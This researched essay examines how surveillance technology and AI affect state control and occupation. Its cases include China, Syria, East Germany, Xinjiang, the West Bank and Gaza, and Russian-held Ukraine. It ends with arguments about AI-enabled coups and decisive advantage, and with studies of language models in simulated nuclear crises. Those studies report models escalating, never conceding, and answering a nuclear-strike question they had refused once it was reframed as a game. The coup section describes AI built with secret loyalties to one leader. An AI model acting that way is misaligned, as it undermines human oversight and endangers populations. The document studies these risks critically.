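In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. The episodes came from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports.

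When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values vary), police purchases of the software rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 more contracts for about 18 more episodes of unrest. The average prefecture had only 2.4 episodes a quarter, so a few prefectures with frequent unrest probably account for much of this pattern.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the software's effect on later protests. They had a program find the combination of variables that best predicted local unrest, choosing from 18 weather measures and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Then they checked whether the same "protest weather" produced less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more of the technology. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of purchase.

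| Earlier purchases | Change in the effect of protest weather |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition for the police | Falls by about a quarter |
| Facial recognition and cameras together | Falls by more than half |
| Cameras alone | No clear change |
| AI for other government agencies | Falls by about 5 percent, which could be chance |

If weather that favors protest would normally raise unrest from four episodes to eight, a prefecture with more facial recognition would see an estimated seven. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

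Police did not get the software by chance, so prefectures that bought more of it may also have controlled protest better in other ways. AI bought by other agencies had no clear effect, which counts against the explanation that capable governments simply buy more technology. Censorship is harder to rule out. If police who buy facial recognition also get better at keeping protests out of the news, GDELT will record a decline that didn't happen. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so this problem is less likely but still possible.

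Police departments that bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits took desk jobs. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that AI reduces the labor needed for control. But it covers new hires, not the size of the force, and departments may have had other reasons to hire less. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

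*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that studies of digital surveillance conflict partly because they group visible cameras, which make people restrain themselves or move out of view, with systems that let the police identify people and intervene. That distinction fits the finding that cameras without facial recognition did little. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as people get used to being watched and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. If so, a study that covers only a system's first years will overstate its lasting effect.

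### Internet access and killing in Syria

Unlike China's police, who could go anywhere in their country, Syria's government could not reach all of its territory during the civil war that began in 2011. The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied how the government's control of the internet affected the way it killed people. An early study, described in West's *Syria* (2015), compared daily killings with nationwide internet shutdowns and found that state violence rose during them.

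Gohdes then compared regions, training software to sort records of government killings by whether the killers had singled out the victim. Gohdes (2014) reported that, from June 2013 to April 2014, about one killing in four was targeted in regions with full internet access, and fewer than one in ten in regions with none. In the finished article, *Repression Technology* (2020), she argues that an open network lets the government gather information about individuals, while a shutdown hampers the opposition but also deprives the government of that information.

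The main threat to this conclusion is that the government decided who had internet access. It may have cut the internet where it was about to shell a town anyway, or left it on to reward loyal areas. Kalyvas's theory suggests another explanation, since a government that controls an area has informers there and can kill selectively with or without the internet. CPH Tech Policy Brief, summarizing Gohdes's later book, reports that digital surveillance mattered less where the government had people on the ground. Software may therefore partly replace informers, but even with full internet access about three-quarters of the killings were untargeted.

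A shutdown might also hide killings from the people who record them. Gohdes estimated how many deaths went unrecorded and found no systematic difference between days with and without internet.

### What informers cost East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on human informers. In the 1980s about one percent of the population secretly reported on colleagues, neighbors and friends. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines how this surveillance affected people after the state disappeared in 1990.

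East Germany's central government made nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office decided how densely to spy. Neighboring counties on either side of a district border could therefore have much the same government but quite different numbers of informers. Lichter and colleagues compared such counties using surveys taken after reunification. Because the Stasi might have recruited more informers in counties with local trouble, the researchers used only the part of each county's spying that they could predict from spying in the rest of its district.

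An increase in spying of one standard deviation, a bit over a third of the average level, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. It also cut personal income by 84 euros a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Fewer people were self-employed or intended to vote. Trust fell before the economic losses appeared, which supports the view that the loss of trust led to them.

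East Germany had only 15 districts, so the results depend on the choices of a few offices, and any other difference between districts could distort the results. Planners had intended to concentrate some industries in particular districts, which could have affected later incomes. Lichter and colleagues reply that the planners drew the borders hastily and unsystematically. The effects were also larger at borders that cut through a single old province, where people on both sides shared a history.

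The study measures damage that people suffered after the regime fell, so it can't show how much output East Germany itself lost. It does support Brooks's argument that close monitoring harms work that depends on trust and initiative.

Cameras may not do the same damage as informers, because they don't require people to betray their friends. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese cities from 2014 to 2019, using the presence of local camera manufacturers to predict where governments installed more cameras. Crime fell more steeply in cities with denser camera networks, and residents felt safer, worked longer hours and reported more satisfaction with the government. The satisfaction figures may be too high, because people under surveillance have a reason to give the safe answer.

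### Software and manpower in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in China's far west, is home to about 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. After a series of riots and attacks, some by Uyghur militants, the Communist Party put Chen Quanguo in charge of the region in August 2016. He expanded surveillance there far beyond the level in the rest of China.

The central software was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collected data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its mobile app for a 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The app flagged people for officers to investigate if they used an unusual amount of electricity, rarely used their front door or drove a car registered to someone else. Most of this relied on simple if-then rules, not advanced AI.

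According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. Many researchers estimate that the camps held around a million people at their peak. China says that they were vocational training centers and that everyone had "graduated" by the end of 2019.

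The platform came with a large increase in staff. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold used recruitment notices to count about 90,000 police-related jobs that Xinjiang advertised in the year after Chen arrived, mostly for assistant police on contracts. That is nearly 4 per 1,000 inhabitants on top of the existing force, though the government may not have filled every post. Domestic security spending nearly doubled in 2017. The government also mobilized more than a million officials to stay in rural homes, where they reported on the families' religious habits and opinions.

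*Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a similar merger of digital technology and grassroots organizations across China. In Xinjiang, the government needed officers to collect much of the data, and the software gave officers more people to visit, question and detain. Beraja and colleagues, by contrast, found lower police hiring. Their main analysis leaves out contracts issued by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of Xinjiang's police AI contracts. Their result also describes places where police expected occasional protests, while Xinjiang's government treated much of the population as suspect.

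Chinese officials stress that Xinjiang had no terrorist attacks after 2016. But the state also held so many people in camps and put so many officers on the streets that nobody can say how much the software contributed.

### The protests of November 2022

On November 24, 2022, a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed ten people by the official count. Many Chinese believed that Covid lockdown barriers had kept residents from escaping, which officials denied. Ürümqi residents protested the next day, and within the week people were demonstrating in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, many holding blank sheets of paper. At the time, officials were using phone health apps to help restrict the movements of most city residents.

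The protests illustrate both information problems. Surveillance of known dissidents offered little warning, because many participants had never protested before. Millions of people also learned from the fire, at the same moment, that others were angry too, and censors had no words to search for on a blank page. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* presents a theoretical model in which surveillance creates fear but can also encourage dissent when citizens have public information, because it gives them an opportunity to coordinate.

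Officials probably knew that people were tired of the Covid rules, since the government had already loosened some on November 11, even if they couldn't predict when or where protests would start. Surveillance worked much better afterwards. Participants told reporters that police had called people whose phones had been near the demonstrations, and the protests faded within days. But the government also dropped most of its lockdown rules on December 7, so it is unclear how much of the calm came from fear and how much from the concession.

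*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*) argues that digital surveillance can silence critics and identify opponents, at least in the short run, but doubts that AI can deliver large-scale prediction and prevention. It describes China as alternating between tightening control and abruptly loosening it, a pattern consistent with the sudden end of the zero-COVID policy in December 2022. Forecasts that AI will make dictatorship permanent assume that software can overcome this limit on prediction and prevention.

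### From ruling one's own people to ruling others

These governments already had many of the institutions that an occupier lacks. Golden Shield used China's national identity-card system to flag petitioners, and local officers met them at the station. In Iraq in 2003 the coalition had few working police and no comparable system. According to *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), the effect of technology that the Chinese company Huawei supplied to other countries depended on the recipient's institutions. It helped autocracies with digital repression but had no such effect in democracies. An occupier that bought the same equipment would still lack the institutions needed to use it.

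Legitimacy also affects how people respond to surveillance. Many residents of Chinese cities seem to welcome cameras, perhaps because they think the cameras protect them from thieves, but people are likely to see a foreign army's cameras differently. More people may also be willing to organize against a foreign ruler. If 600 of the 1,000 discontented people in the earlier example would organize protests, arresting them would cost 12 million yuan even with perfect information, which is more than the welfare would cost. Xu limits his theory to stable dictatorships that are trying to prevent mass protest, and few newly occupied territories fit that description.

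Of these cases, Xinjiang probably comes closest to outsiders ruling a hostile population, and it needed the most staff. It has less than 2 percent of China's population, so the rest of the country could supply money and staff on a scale few occupiers could match.

East Germany had plenty of local agents, but its government depended on a foreign power. Soviet troops put down a national uprising there in 1953. In the autumn of 1989 the Stasi's informers reported on growing demonstrations, but Soviet troops stayed in their barracks and the government lost control within weeks.

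## Reports from territories now occupied with digital surveillance

Israel in the West Bank and Russia in southern and eastern Ukraine both rule large populations, many of whom reject their rule. Both keep many soldiers there and use modern systems to collect data on residents. Most of the evidence comes from human rights groups, leaked documents, unnamed officers and the governments they accuse. The presence of cameras, which anyone can photograph, is therefore better established than claims about the software behind them.

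### Faces and phone calls in the West Bank

The Israeli army directly controls H2, a district of the Palestinian city of Hebron. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes a checkpoint there with two turnstiles and at least 24 cameras on the outside. Palestinian residents pass through it to reach work, schools and clinics, while the Israeli settlers in H2 don't have to use such checkpoints. Residents told Amnesty that they came across a new facial-recognition system, Red Wolf, at the checkpoint in 2022.

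According to a Jordan News account of the findings, Red Wolf shows soldiers a green signal to let a person pass, yellow to question him or red to arrest him. When it doesn't recognize someone, soldiers add his details to the database. One resident told Amnesty International that people missing from the database can't get through to their homes. This gives residents a strong reason to let the army register them.

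The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* quotes the army's reply that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations". No public figures show how often Red Wolf misidentifies people or how many arrests it has led to.

The army also stores phone calls. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* (August 2025), a joint investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, reports that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, used to keep the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects on its own servers. After its commander met Microsoft's chief executive in 2021, the unit began storing the calls of millions of people on the company's cloud.

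The investigation relies on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held Israeli military data equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units. One person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to hear that much, so the army could search it only with software.

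Some officers said the system had saved Israeli lives by catching people who talked about planning attacks. Another said that when the army wants to arrest someone without a good reason, the stored calls are "where they find the excuse". If that is common, it weakens deterrence, because the army has something incriminating on file about nearly everyone and can arrest even people who stay out of trouble.

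In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms. In September, its president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that a new review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of those services. The review's finding is hard to reconcile with the army's earlier statement that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data.

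Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms the September findings and says that neither the company nor its lawyers looked at the ministry's files. The ministry's use of the storage is therefore well established, but the claim that the files held ordinary people's calls still depends on the journalists' sources and documents.

The army may have lost little when Microsoft cut it off. Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, according to *Guardian* reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Still, an occupier that rents its surveillance from a foreign company depends on that company's cooperation. Israeli justice officials had warned in 2022 that lawsuits abroad could interrupt the service.

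Microsoft expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from the unit over five years. If the total was $500 million, the unit would pay $100 million a year, or about $20 a year for each of the roughly five million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. The same money would pay for 1,000 soldiers at $100,000 each per year.

Digital surveillance did not enable Israel to withdraw its soldiers from the West Bank. In early 2025 the army sent tanks into the territory for the first time in more than twenty years, and the UN estimated that the army's operations forced about 40,000 people out of refugee camps in the north.

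### Software that suggests targets in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups in Gaza. *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (Schrader, 2024) gives the reported number of suspects as 37,000. Intelligence officers said they spent only seconds checking each person, mostly to confirm that he was a man. Fortune (2024) could not verify the accounts of the officers, who were unnamed.

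RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* repeats the claim that the army tolerated an error rate of about 10 percent. If that rate applied to the whole list of roughly 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on it by mistake.

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), says in a statement last updated in October 2026 that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and does not list people approved for attack. It says another tool, Habsora, suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to examine. By its account, an analyst must check each suggestion, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on each strike.

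In both accounts, software directs analysts' attention and people approve the result. The accounts differ on how carefully those people check, which outsiders can't observe. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools used in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and rough approximations. Human approval can't fully correct for these flaws if every reviewer sees the same data.

Like the American targeting software in Iran, these tools help an army find things to destroy. Israeli officials now estimate that Hamas has about 30,000 armed men, roughly as many as they estimated before the war, so it seems to have replaced most of the fighters it lost, though perhaps not their experience.

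### Who governed Gaza in late 2026

Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025. At the end of November 2026, Israeli forces controlled around 65 percent of Gaza's territory, according to Williams and Hodali in *Israel to allow first batch of international peacekeepers into Gaza*. Hamas held about 30 percent, according to The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace hails Gaza ‘turning point’*, and most of Gaza's roughly two million people live in that part.

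The Washington Institute's *One Year After the Gaza Ceasefire (Part 2)* reports that Hamas dissolved its government in July and formally transferred authority to a committee of Palestinian technocrats. The committee has not been able to take over because Israel insists that Hamas disarm first.

In practice Hamas still runs most government offices. According to Israeli defense officials' figures that Ynet published in November, 22 of the 25 prewar municipalities and all 17 ministries were working again, and Hamas had about 50,000 officials besides its armed men. Eight of the municipalities had previously operated in areas the Israeli army held. Israel National News' *80,000 operatives* adds that Hamas's police have returned to the streets and that a committee is collecting back taxes on goods merchants brought in during the war.

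That is about 15 armed men and 25 officials per 1,000 people in a population of two million, a larger presence than the coalition had in Iraq. They speak the language and know the neighborhoods.

Hamas's control is uneven. The Washington Institute, citing an Israeli monitoring firm, describes continuity in the central districts but clan fighting and crime in the north and south, where Hamas relies on a covert unit to punish dissent. It also argues that Hamas's shift from a central government to informal networks reduced its exposure to Israeli intelligence.

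Some people involved are more skeptical of Hamas's strength. In June a person familiar with the diplomacy told *The Jerusalem Post* that "Hamas doesn't call the shots" and controls less of Gaza than it used to (*When will Hamas disarm under Gaza peace plan?*). The November figures also come from officials whose government uses Hamas's survival to justify blocking reconstruction. But neither source identifies anyone else who was running the ministries.

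On November 29, Israel's security cabinet approved a first "pilot" contingent of an International Stabilization Force and gave it one task, disarming Hamas. Malvisi (2026), in *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?*, notes that the force's UN mandate also includes protecting civilians and training Palestinian police. According to the Times of Israel, the peacekeepers are unlikely to use force to disarm anyone. JNS's *Gaza administrative committee welcomes stabilization force arrangements* (2026) reports that on December 2 the committee's head still hoped to start work inside Gaza.

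Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas runs, says that more than 74,000 Palestinians have died since October 2023. After those deaths, Israel held most of the land, but Hamas governed most of the people. Israel has not tried to govern them, so the war there is not a test of whether surveillance would have helped it do so. But Israel had intercepted calls for years, and this neither prevented the attack of October 2023 nor later stopped Hamas from collecting taxes in places without Israeli soldiers.

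### Screening, passports and detention in Russian-held Ukraine

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in September 2022, though it held only parts of some of them. The UN regards the territory Russia holds as occupied. Russia says it will stay permanently, which gives residents a reason to cooperate that Americans could not give Iraqis, because informers are less likely to be abandoned if the occupier stays.

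In 2022 Russian forces put people leaving Mariupol and other places through what they called filtration. Human Rights Watch's *We Had No Choice* (2022) describes officials taking fingerprints and photographs, searching phones and asking about political views. Researchers at Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab identified at least 21 sites used for filtration in and around the Donetsk region. Soldiers also searched phones at checkpoints, so many residents deleted messages and photographs before they traveled. Most witnesses describe someone searching a phone by hand, with no sign of advanced AI.

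By the end of May 2022, Russia had also cut off Ukrainian mobile networks in much of the Kherson region and was routing internet traffic through Russian providers. This let it block Ukrainian news and made calls and messages easier to monitor.

Passports brought most of the remaining residents into Russian records. A decree of April 2023 classed residents who hadn't taken Russian citizenship by July 2024 as foreigners who could be deported. People without Russian passports had trouble getting pensions and medical care. In March 2025 Russia's interior minister said the state had issued about 3.5 million passports in the four regions. As in Hebron, people registered because daily life was very difficult otherwise.

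Russia needed local people to run the towns it occupied. In Melitopol, soldiers abducted the elected mayor in March 2022, and a city council member replaced him. Some Ukrainian teachers, police officers and officials stayed in their jobs, and Russia sent in others from its own regions.

The fullest account is the UN human rights office's *Human Rights Situation during the Russian Occupation of Territory of Ukraine and Its Aftermath* (2024), which draws on more than 2,300 interviews. It documents arbitrary detention, often with torture, and reports that the occupying authorities encouraged people to inform on one another. In March 2025 a separate UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russia's enforced disappearances of civilians were crimes against humanity. Ukraine's human rights commissioner has estimated that Russia holds around 16,000 civilians, but nobody can check this figure independently.

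In January 2024 Ukrainian military intelligence estimated the force at 462,000 soldiers and 35,000 members of the National Guard, which polices the occupied areas. For every 1,000 of the 3.5 million passport holders, that is 10 guards, or about 140 personnel in total. Most of the soldiers were fighting at the front, but they were close enough to put down an uprising. There is no reliable total for what Moscow has spent on the occupation, though it pays for reconstruction and most of the regional budgets.

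Residents of Kherson, Melitopol and other towns marched against the Russian occupation in March 2022, and soldiers broke up the crowds with stun grenades and gunfire. Partisans later sabotaged railways and killed several officials who worked for Russia, including Dmytro Savluchenko in Kherson in June 2022. There is no reliable count of such attacks because Russia and Ukraine both have reasons to misreport them.

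### Which costs fell

| Cost | West Bank and Gaza | Russian-held Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Finding opponents | Probably lower per person watched, but nobody has published how accurate the systems are | Probably lower, since phones and passport files reveal contacts and addresses, but informers still matter |
| Arresting and guarding | No visible saving: soldiers still staff checkpoints and raid towns | No visible saving: tens of thousands of guards, with an army nearby |
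| Administering | Little change: the Palestinian Authority runs most services in West Bank towns, and Hamas runs them in its part of Gaza | Records may be cheaper to keep, but Russia needs local staff and sends its own |
| Keeping agents loyal | Unclear, though intelligence officers leaked details of the systems | Still costly: partisans target local officials, who need protection |
| Damage from resistance | Very high in Gaza and still serious in the West Bank | Lower after 2022, for several possible reasons |
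| Lost output | Higher: after October 2023 Israel shut out most of the West Bank workers it had employed | Higher: fighting wrecked cities, and many workers fled |

The two columns are weakest in the same place. Neither government publishes how many of the people it flagged turned out to be opponents.

Both governments also restrict access. Israel kept foreign journalists from entering Gaza independently for most of the war. Russia doesn't let UN human rights monitors into the occupied regions, so the UN interviewed mostly people who had left or whose towns Ukraine had recaptured. These people are more likely to have suffered under or opposed the occupation than those who stayed and adapted. Their interviews are therefore good evidence of what Russian forces did but poor evidence of how many residents accept Russian rule. People who remain can't speak freely, so calm interviews with them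 on Russian television reveal very little about what they think.

### Why Russian rule has held

Russia's occupation of parts of Ukraine is the best recent counterexample to the idea that conquerors struggle to govern. In the occupied areas, Russia collected taxes, ran schools and drafted men into its army. Ukraine's army retook the city of Kherson in November 2022, but through 2025 no occupied town freed itself by an uprising.

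Flight explains part of this. The UN estimated that 350,000 people left Mariupol, which had about 430,000 inhabitants before the invasion. People who hated or feared the Russians had the strongest reasons to go, and their departure left the occupier with fewer opponents to find. Parts of Donetsk and Luhansk had also been under Russian-backed rule since 2014, so Russia had local police and officials there from the start.

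In Kherson, soldiers had mostly ended the large protests by late April 2022, a month before Russia took lasting control of the region's networks, which suggests that force came first. Phone searches had already begun by then, so technology may have had some effect. But after the Second World War, the Soviet Union suppressed a much stronger armed resistance in western Ukraine without digital surveillance, using paper files, informers and the deportation of about 200,000 people.

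Technology probably helped Russia establish control faster. Within about three years it had a file on nearly everyone who stayed, and anyone who wanted to organize had to assume their phone was unsafe. Russia used this information to repress more people, as the authorities in Xinjiang had done. The UN found that Russian forces first targeted people they considered a security threat and later anyone they thought opposed the occupation.

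## Arguments and simulations about what more advanced AI would change

In Xinjiang, the West Bank and Russian-held Ukraine, governments have used surveillance software alongside large numbers of police and soldiers. Some writers expect rulers to need far fewer people once machines can patrol and make arrests as well as watch. Nobody has governed a territory that way, so the evidence is mostly theories and analogies with past wars, plus some simulated crises in which language models play the governments.

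### Machines in place of soldiers and police

In *Blood and robots* (2019), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that European colonialism ended partly because occupation takes so much labor. Heavy bombers and submarines are little use against a crowd, so powerful states found it cheaper to rely on local dictators. He thinks automated ground vehicles could make occupation attractive again by patrolling and doing other routine work at much lower cost. In his slides, *Democracy and Robots*, he calls the possible result a "second colonial era".

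The slides describe a state that can make something, buy it or take it by force, and takes it when taking is cheap. Suppose a state buys $20 billion of minerals a year from the territory of 30 million people in the earlier example. Occupying the territory with 600,000 personnel would cost $60 billion a year, so buying is cheaper. If machines cut the force to 60,000 people, who cost $6 billion a year, taking the minerals would be cheaper than buying them as long as the machines cost less than $14 billion a year.

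Minerals are the easiest case for this argument, because robots could guard a mine, and perhaps dig it, without the inhabitants' help. Gartzke also counts subjugating people as conquest. But by Schelling's rule, a conqueror that wants taxes or skilled work needs people to cooperate. Gartzke accepts part of this, since he says in his slides that governments can't coerce a knowledge economy and must rely on rewards.

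Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, applied similar reasoning to dictators in a 2016 post on the blog Duck of Minerva. Rulers stay in power partly by rewarding the people who keep them there, including those who watch and arrest everyone else. Roff argues that weapons that select their own targets, linked to facial recognition and movement tracking, would need no pay or status and would never become jealous or fickle. One objection is that a ruler would still need institutions staffed by people who expect something in return. Roff replies that every past system of terror relied on human enforcers, so the weaknesses of those systems may not carry over to an automated one.

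A comment under the post describes a version that needs much less advanced technology. Remote operators could run riot-control robots from a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could supervise the operators. That would make a mutiny harder, but the ruler's enemies could target those few buildings.

### From a lead in AI to lasting power

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. He argues that a country with a lead of one to three years could then beat its rivals as easily as the American-led coalition beat Iraq in 1991, when 292 coalition soldiers and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died. A dictator with the same technology, he writes, could police his people with millions of obedient robots and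 find the disloyal with near-perfect lie detection, so he would no longer have to fear a coup or a rebellion.

The Gulf War supports only the military half of Aschenbrenner's argument. Saddam Hussein put down a rebellion within weeks of losing the war and stayed in power for another twelve years. When American forces removed him, they could not keep order. Aschenbrenner has no comparable example for his claim about control, because nobody has built the police or lie detectors he describes.

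In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize its own country. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove this need if a leader deployed systems loyal only to him, if someone built a secret loyalty into systems that others trusted, or if a few people kept the most capable AI to themselves. This argument is more plausible than the one about conquest, because people who seize their own state take over courts, tax offices and records that already work.

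Some writers worry that such a regime might never end, an outcome they call stable totalitarianism. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that past totalitarian states were vulnerable when a leader died and his successors were less committed, and that the example of freer countries weakened them. An obedient AI might carry on a dead leader's policies, but freer countries would still exist, so permanent rule at home may depend on dominating other states too.

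Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that much of the early thinking about Bostrom's concept assumed an AI could go from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks. If the same change takes months or years, several countries may reach that level at around the same time, and a decisive lead becomes less likely.

Rivals might also act before anyone had such a lead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), predict that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects to stop it from building superintelligence alone. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits this prediction into three steps, with the United States leading and China as the rival. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months,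 and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

Although these are one analyst's guesses, the reasoning shows how a lead in AI would make assurance harder. The United States could promise not to overthrow China's government, but Delaney doubts that anything could hold it to that promise once it had won.

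### What the losing side could still do

Gartzke's theory contains an argument against his own forecast. If two countries fight with robots and one side's robots win, the losing government can still refuse the winner's terms and build more robots. The winner then has to destroy the factories or start hurting people, and under a strategy of punishment the loser decides when to quit.

The weaker side can also change its targets. If an occupier sends only machines, its opponents have no soldiers to shoot at, and Gartzke thinks they must either attack civilians or accept defeat. He adds that a state fighting with machines may care little about the outcome, so modest losses could persuade it to leave. The United States withdrew from Somalia after 18 of its soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993.

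Automation could therefore move some of the harm of occupation from the occupier's soldiers abroad to its civilians at home. Gartzke deduces this without data, and there is at least one large counterexample. Attacks on civilians can make a weakly committed state determined. After the September 11 attacks killed almost 3,000 people in the United States, the country responded by invading Afghanistan and stayed for twenty years.

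Nuclear weapons give some countries a more reliable deterrent. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that they are easier to hide than to find, and that even one getting through could cause intolerable damage. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome this with better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and thousands of interceptors for each missile. But an attacker would need to be almost perfect. If a rival had 100 hidden launchers and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of disabling each one, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one survived.

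This calculation assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others. A method that disabled all of them at once would avoid the problem, but nobody knows whether one is possible. Weisiger is probably right that a sensible government would not risk its cities on that possibility.

Weisiger also expects opponents to adapt to new weapons, as both armies in Ukraine have done by jamming drones and hanging nets to stop them. He disputes the idea that military AI would bring political control, arguing that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so this second argument matters more for most others.

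### Winning without governing

A winner might not need to control the people it defeated. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive if the country that has it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. He argues that such a country would eventually dominate the world. It would not have to collect taxes or settle disputes in other countries.

Gartzke writes that Israel could have conquered its hostile neighbors, but would then have had to administer large Arab populations. It fought for limited aims instead, which avoided that problem but let its enemies survive to fight again.

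Preventing their recovery would take constant checking. If the winner relies on the defeated government to allow inspections, it must again use compellence. Otherwise it can bomb suspicious sites for as long as it can identify the right buildings. Advanced AI would be easier to police in this way than most weapons because, as Delaney points out, the computing power it needs is currently very concentrated and fairly easy to destroy. A rival that spread its computers out and buried them would be harder to target, much like Iran's missile force.

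The winner would also have to be willing to use its advantage. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union could barely have retaliated against an American nuclear attack, and several senior American officers wanted to strike first. President Eisenhower refused, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Pimpale therefore does not count an advantage as decisive if its owner would never use it. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets a country get its way from one that lets it do so with almost no loss or risk to itself, and suggests that a country with only the first might decide that crushing a rival wasn't worth the lost trade and the risk to its cities.

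A winner that didn't need anyone's labor could expel or kill the defeated population, which is Schelling's exception to the rule that conquerors need collaboration. A winner that wanted to spare the population would still have to worry about attacks. If AI makes weapons of mass destruction cheap enough for small groups, as Aschenbrenner fears, the winner would have more reason to watch a hostile population.

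### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the other two six times and a copy of themselves once, making 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. Every turn, each model predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

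Threats rarely produced compliance. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and in 77 cases (27 percent) the opponent chose a milder action on the next turn. When a model used nuclear weapons on the battlefield, opponents stepped down 18 percent of the time according to Payne's main text and 14 percent according to his appendix. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the menu of actions, even when losing badly.

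The 27 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents stepped down when nobody had threatened them. The rules also discouraged concessions, because the side that chose the more violent action gained territory, and a side won outright once it was far enough ahead. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so any concession moved a model closer to losing, and the game had no equivalent of Fearon's bargaining range.

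Payne's rules may not fully explain the escalation, because models have escalated in other games too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment in which five models each controlled eight imaginary countries during a 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear war.

The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended contests with other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models through a dispute over Greenland. They chose escalation 10.7 percent of the time at first, 28.6 percent when the prompt emphasized coercion, and 10.9 percent when it cited basic norms of international law. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several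 models would not answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

Governments are unlikely to behave like these models. In Sechser's data, real states complied with about 41 percent of compellent threats, while Payne's models never conceded anything in more than 600 moves. Real leaders can lose office or die in a war, and Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. His games are better evidence about the advice a government might get if it consulted such models in a crisis, though 21 games with models that have since been replaced can't settle much about that either. The games also concern only rival governments, so they provide no evidence about ruling a population.

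### How AI could affect each cost of control

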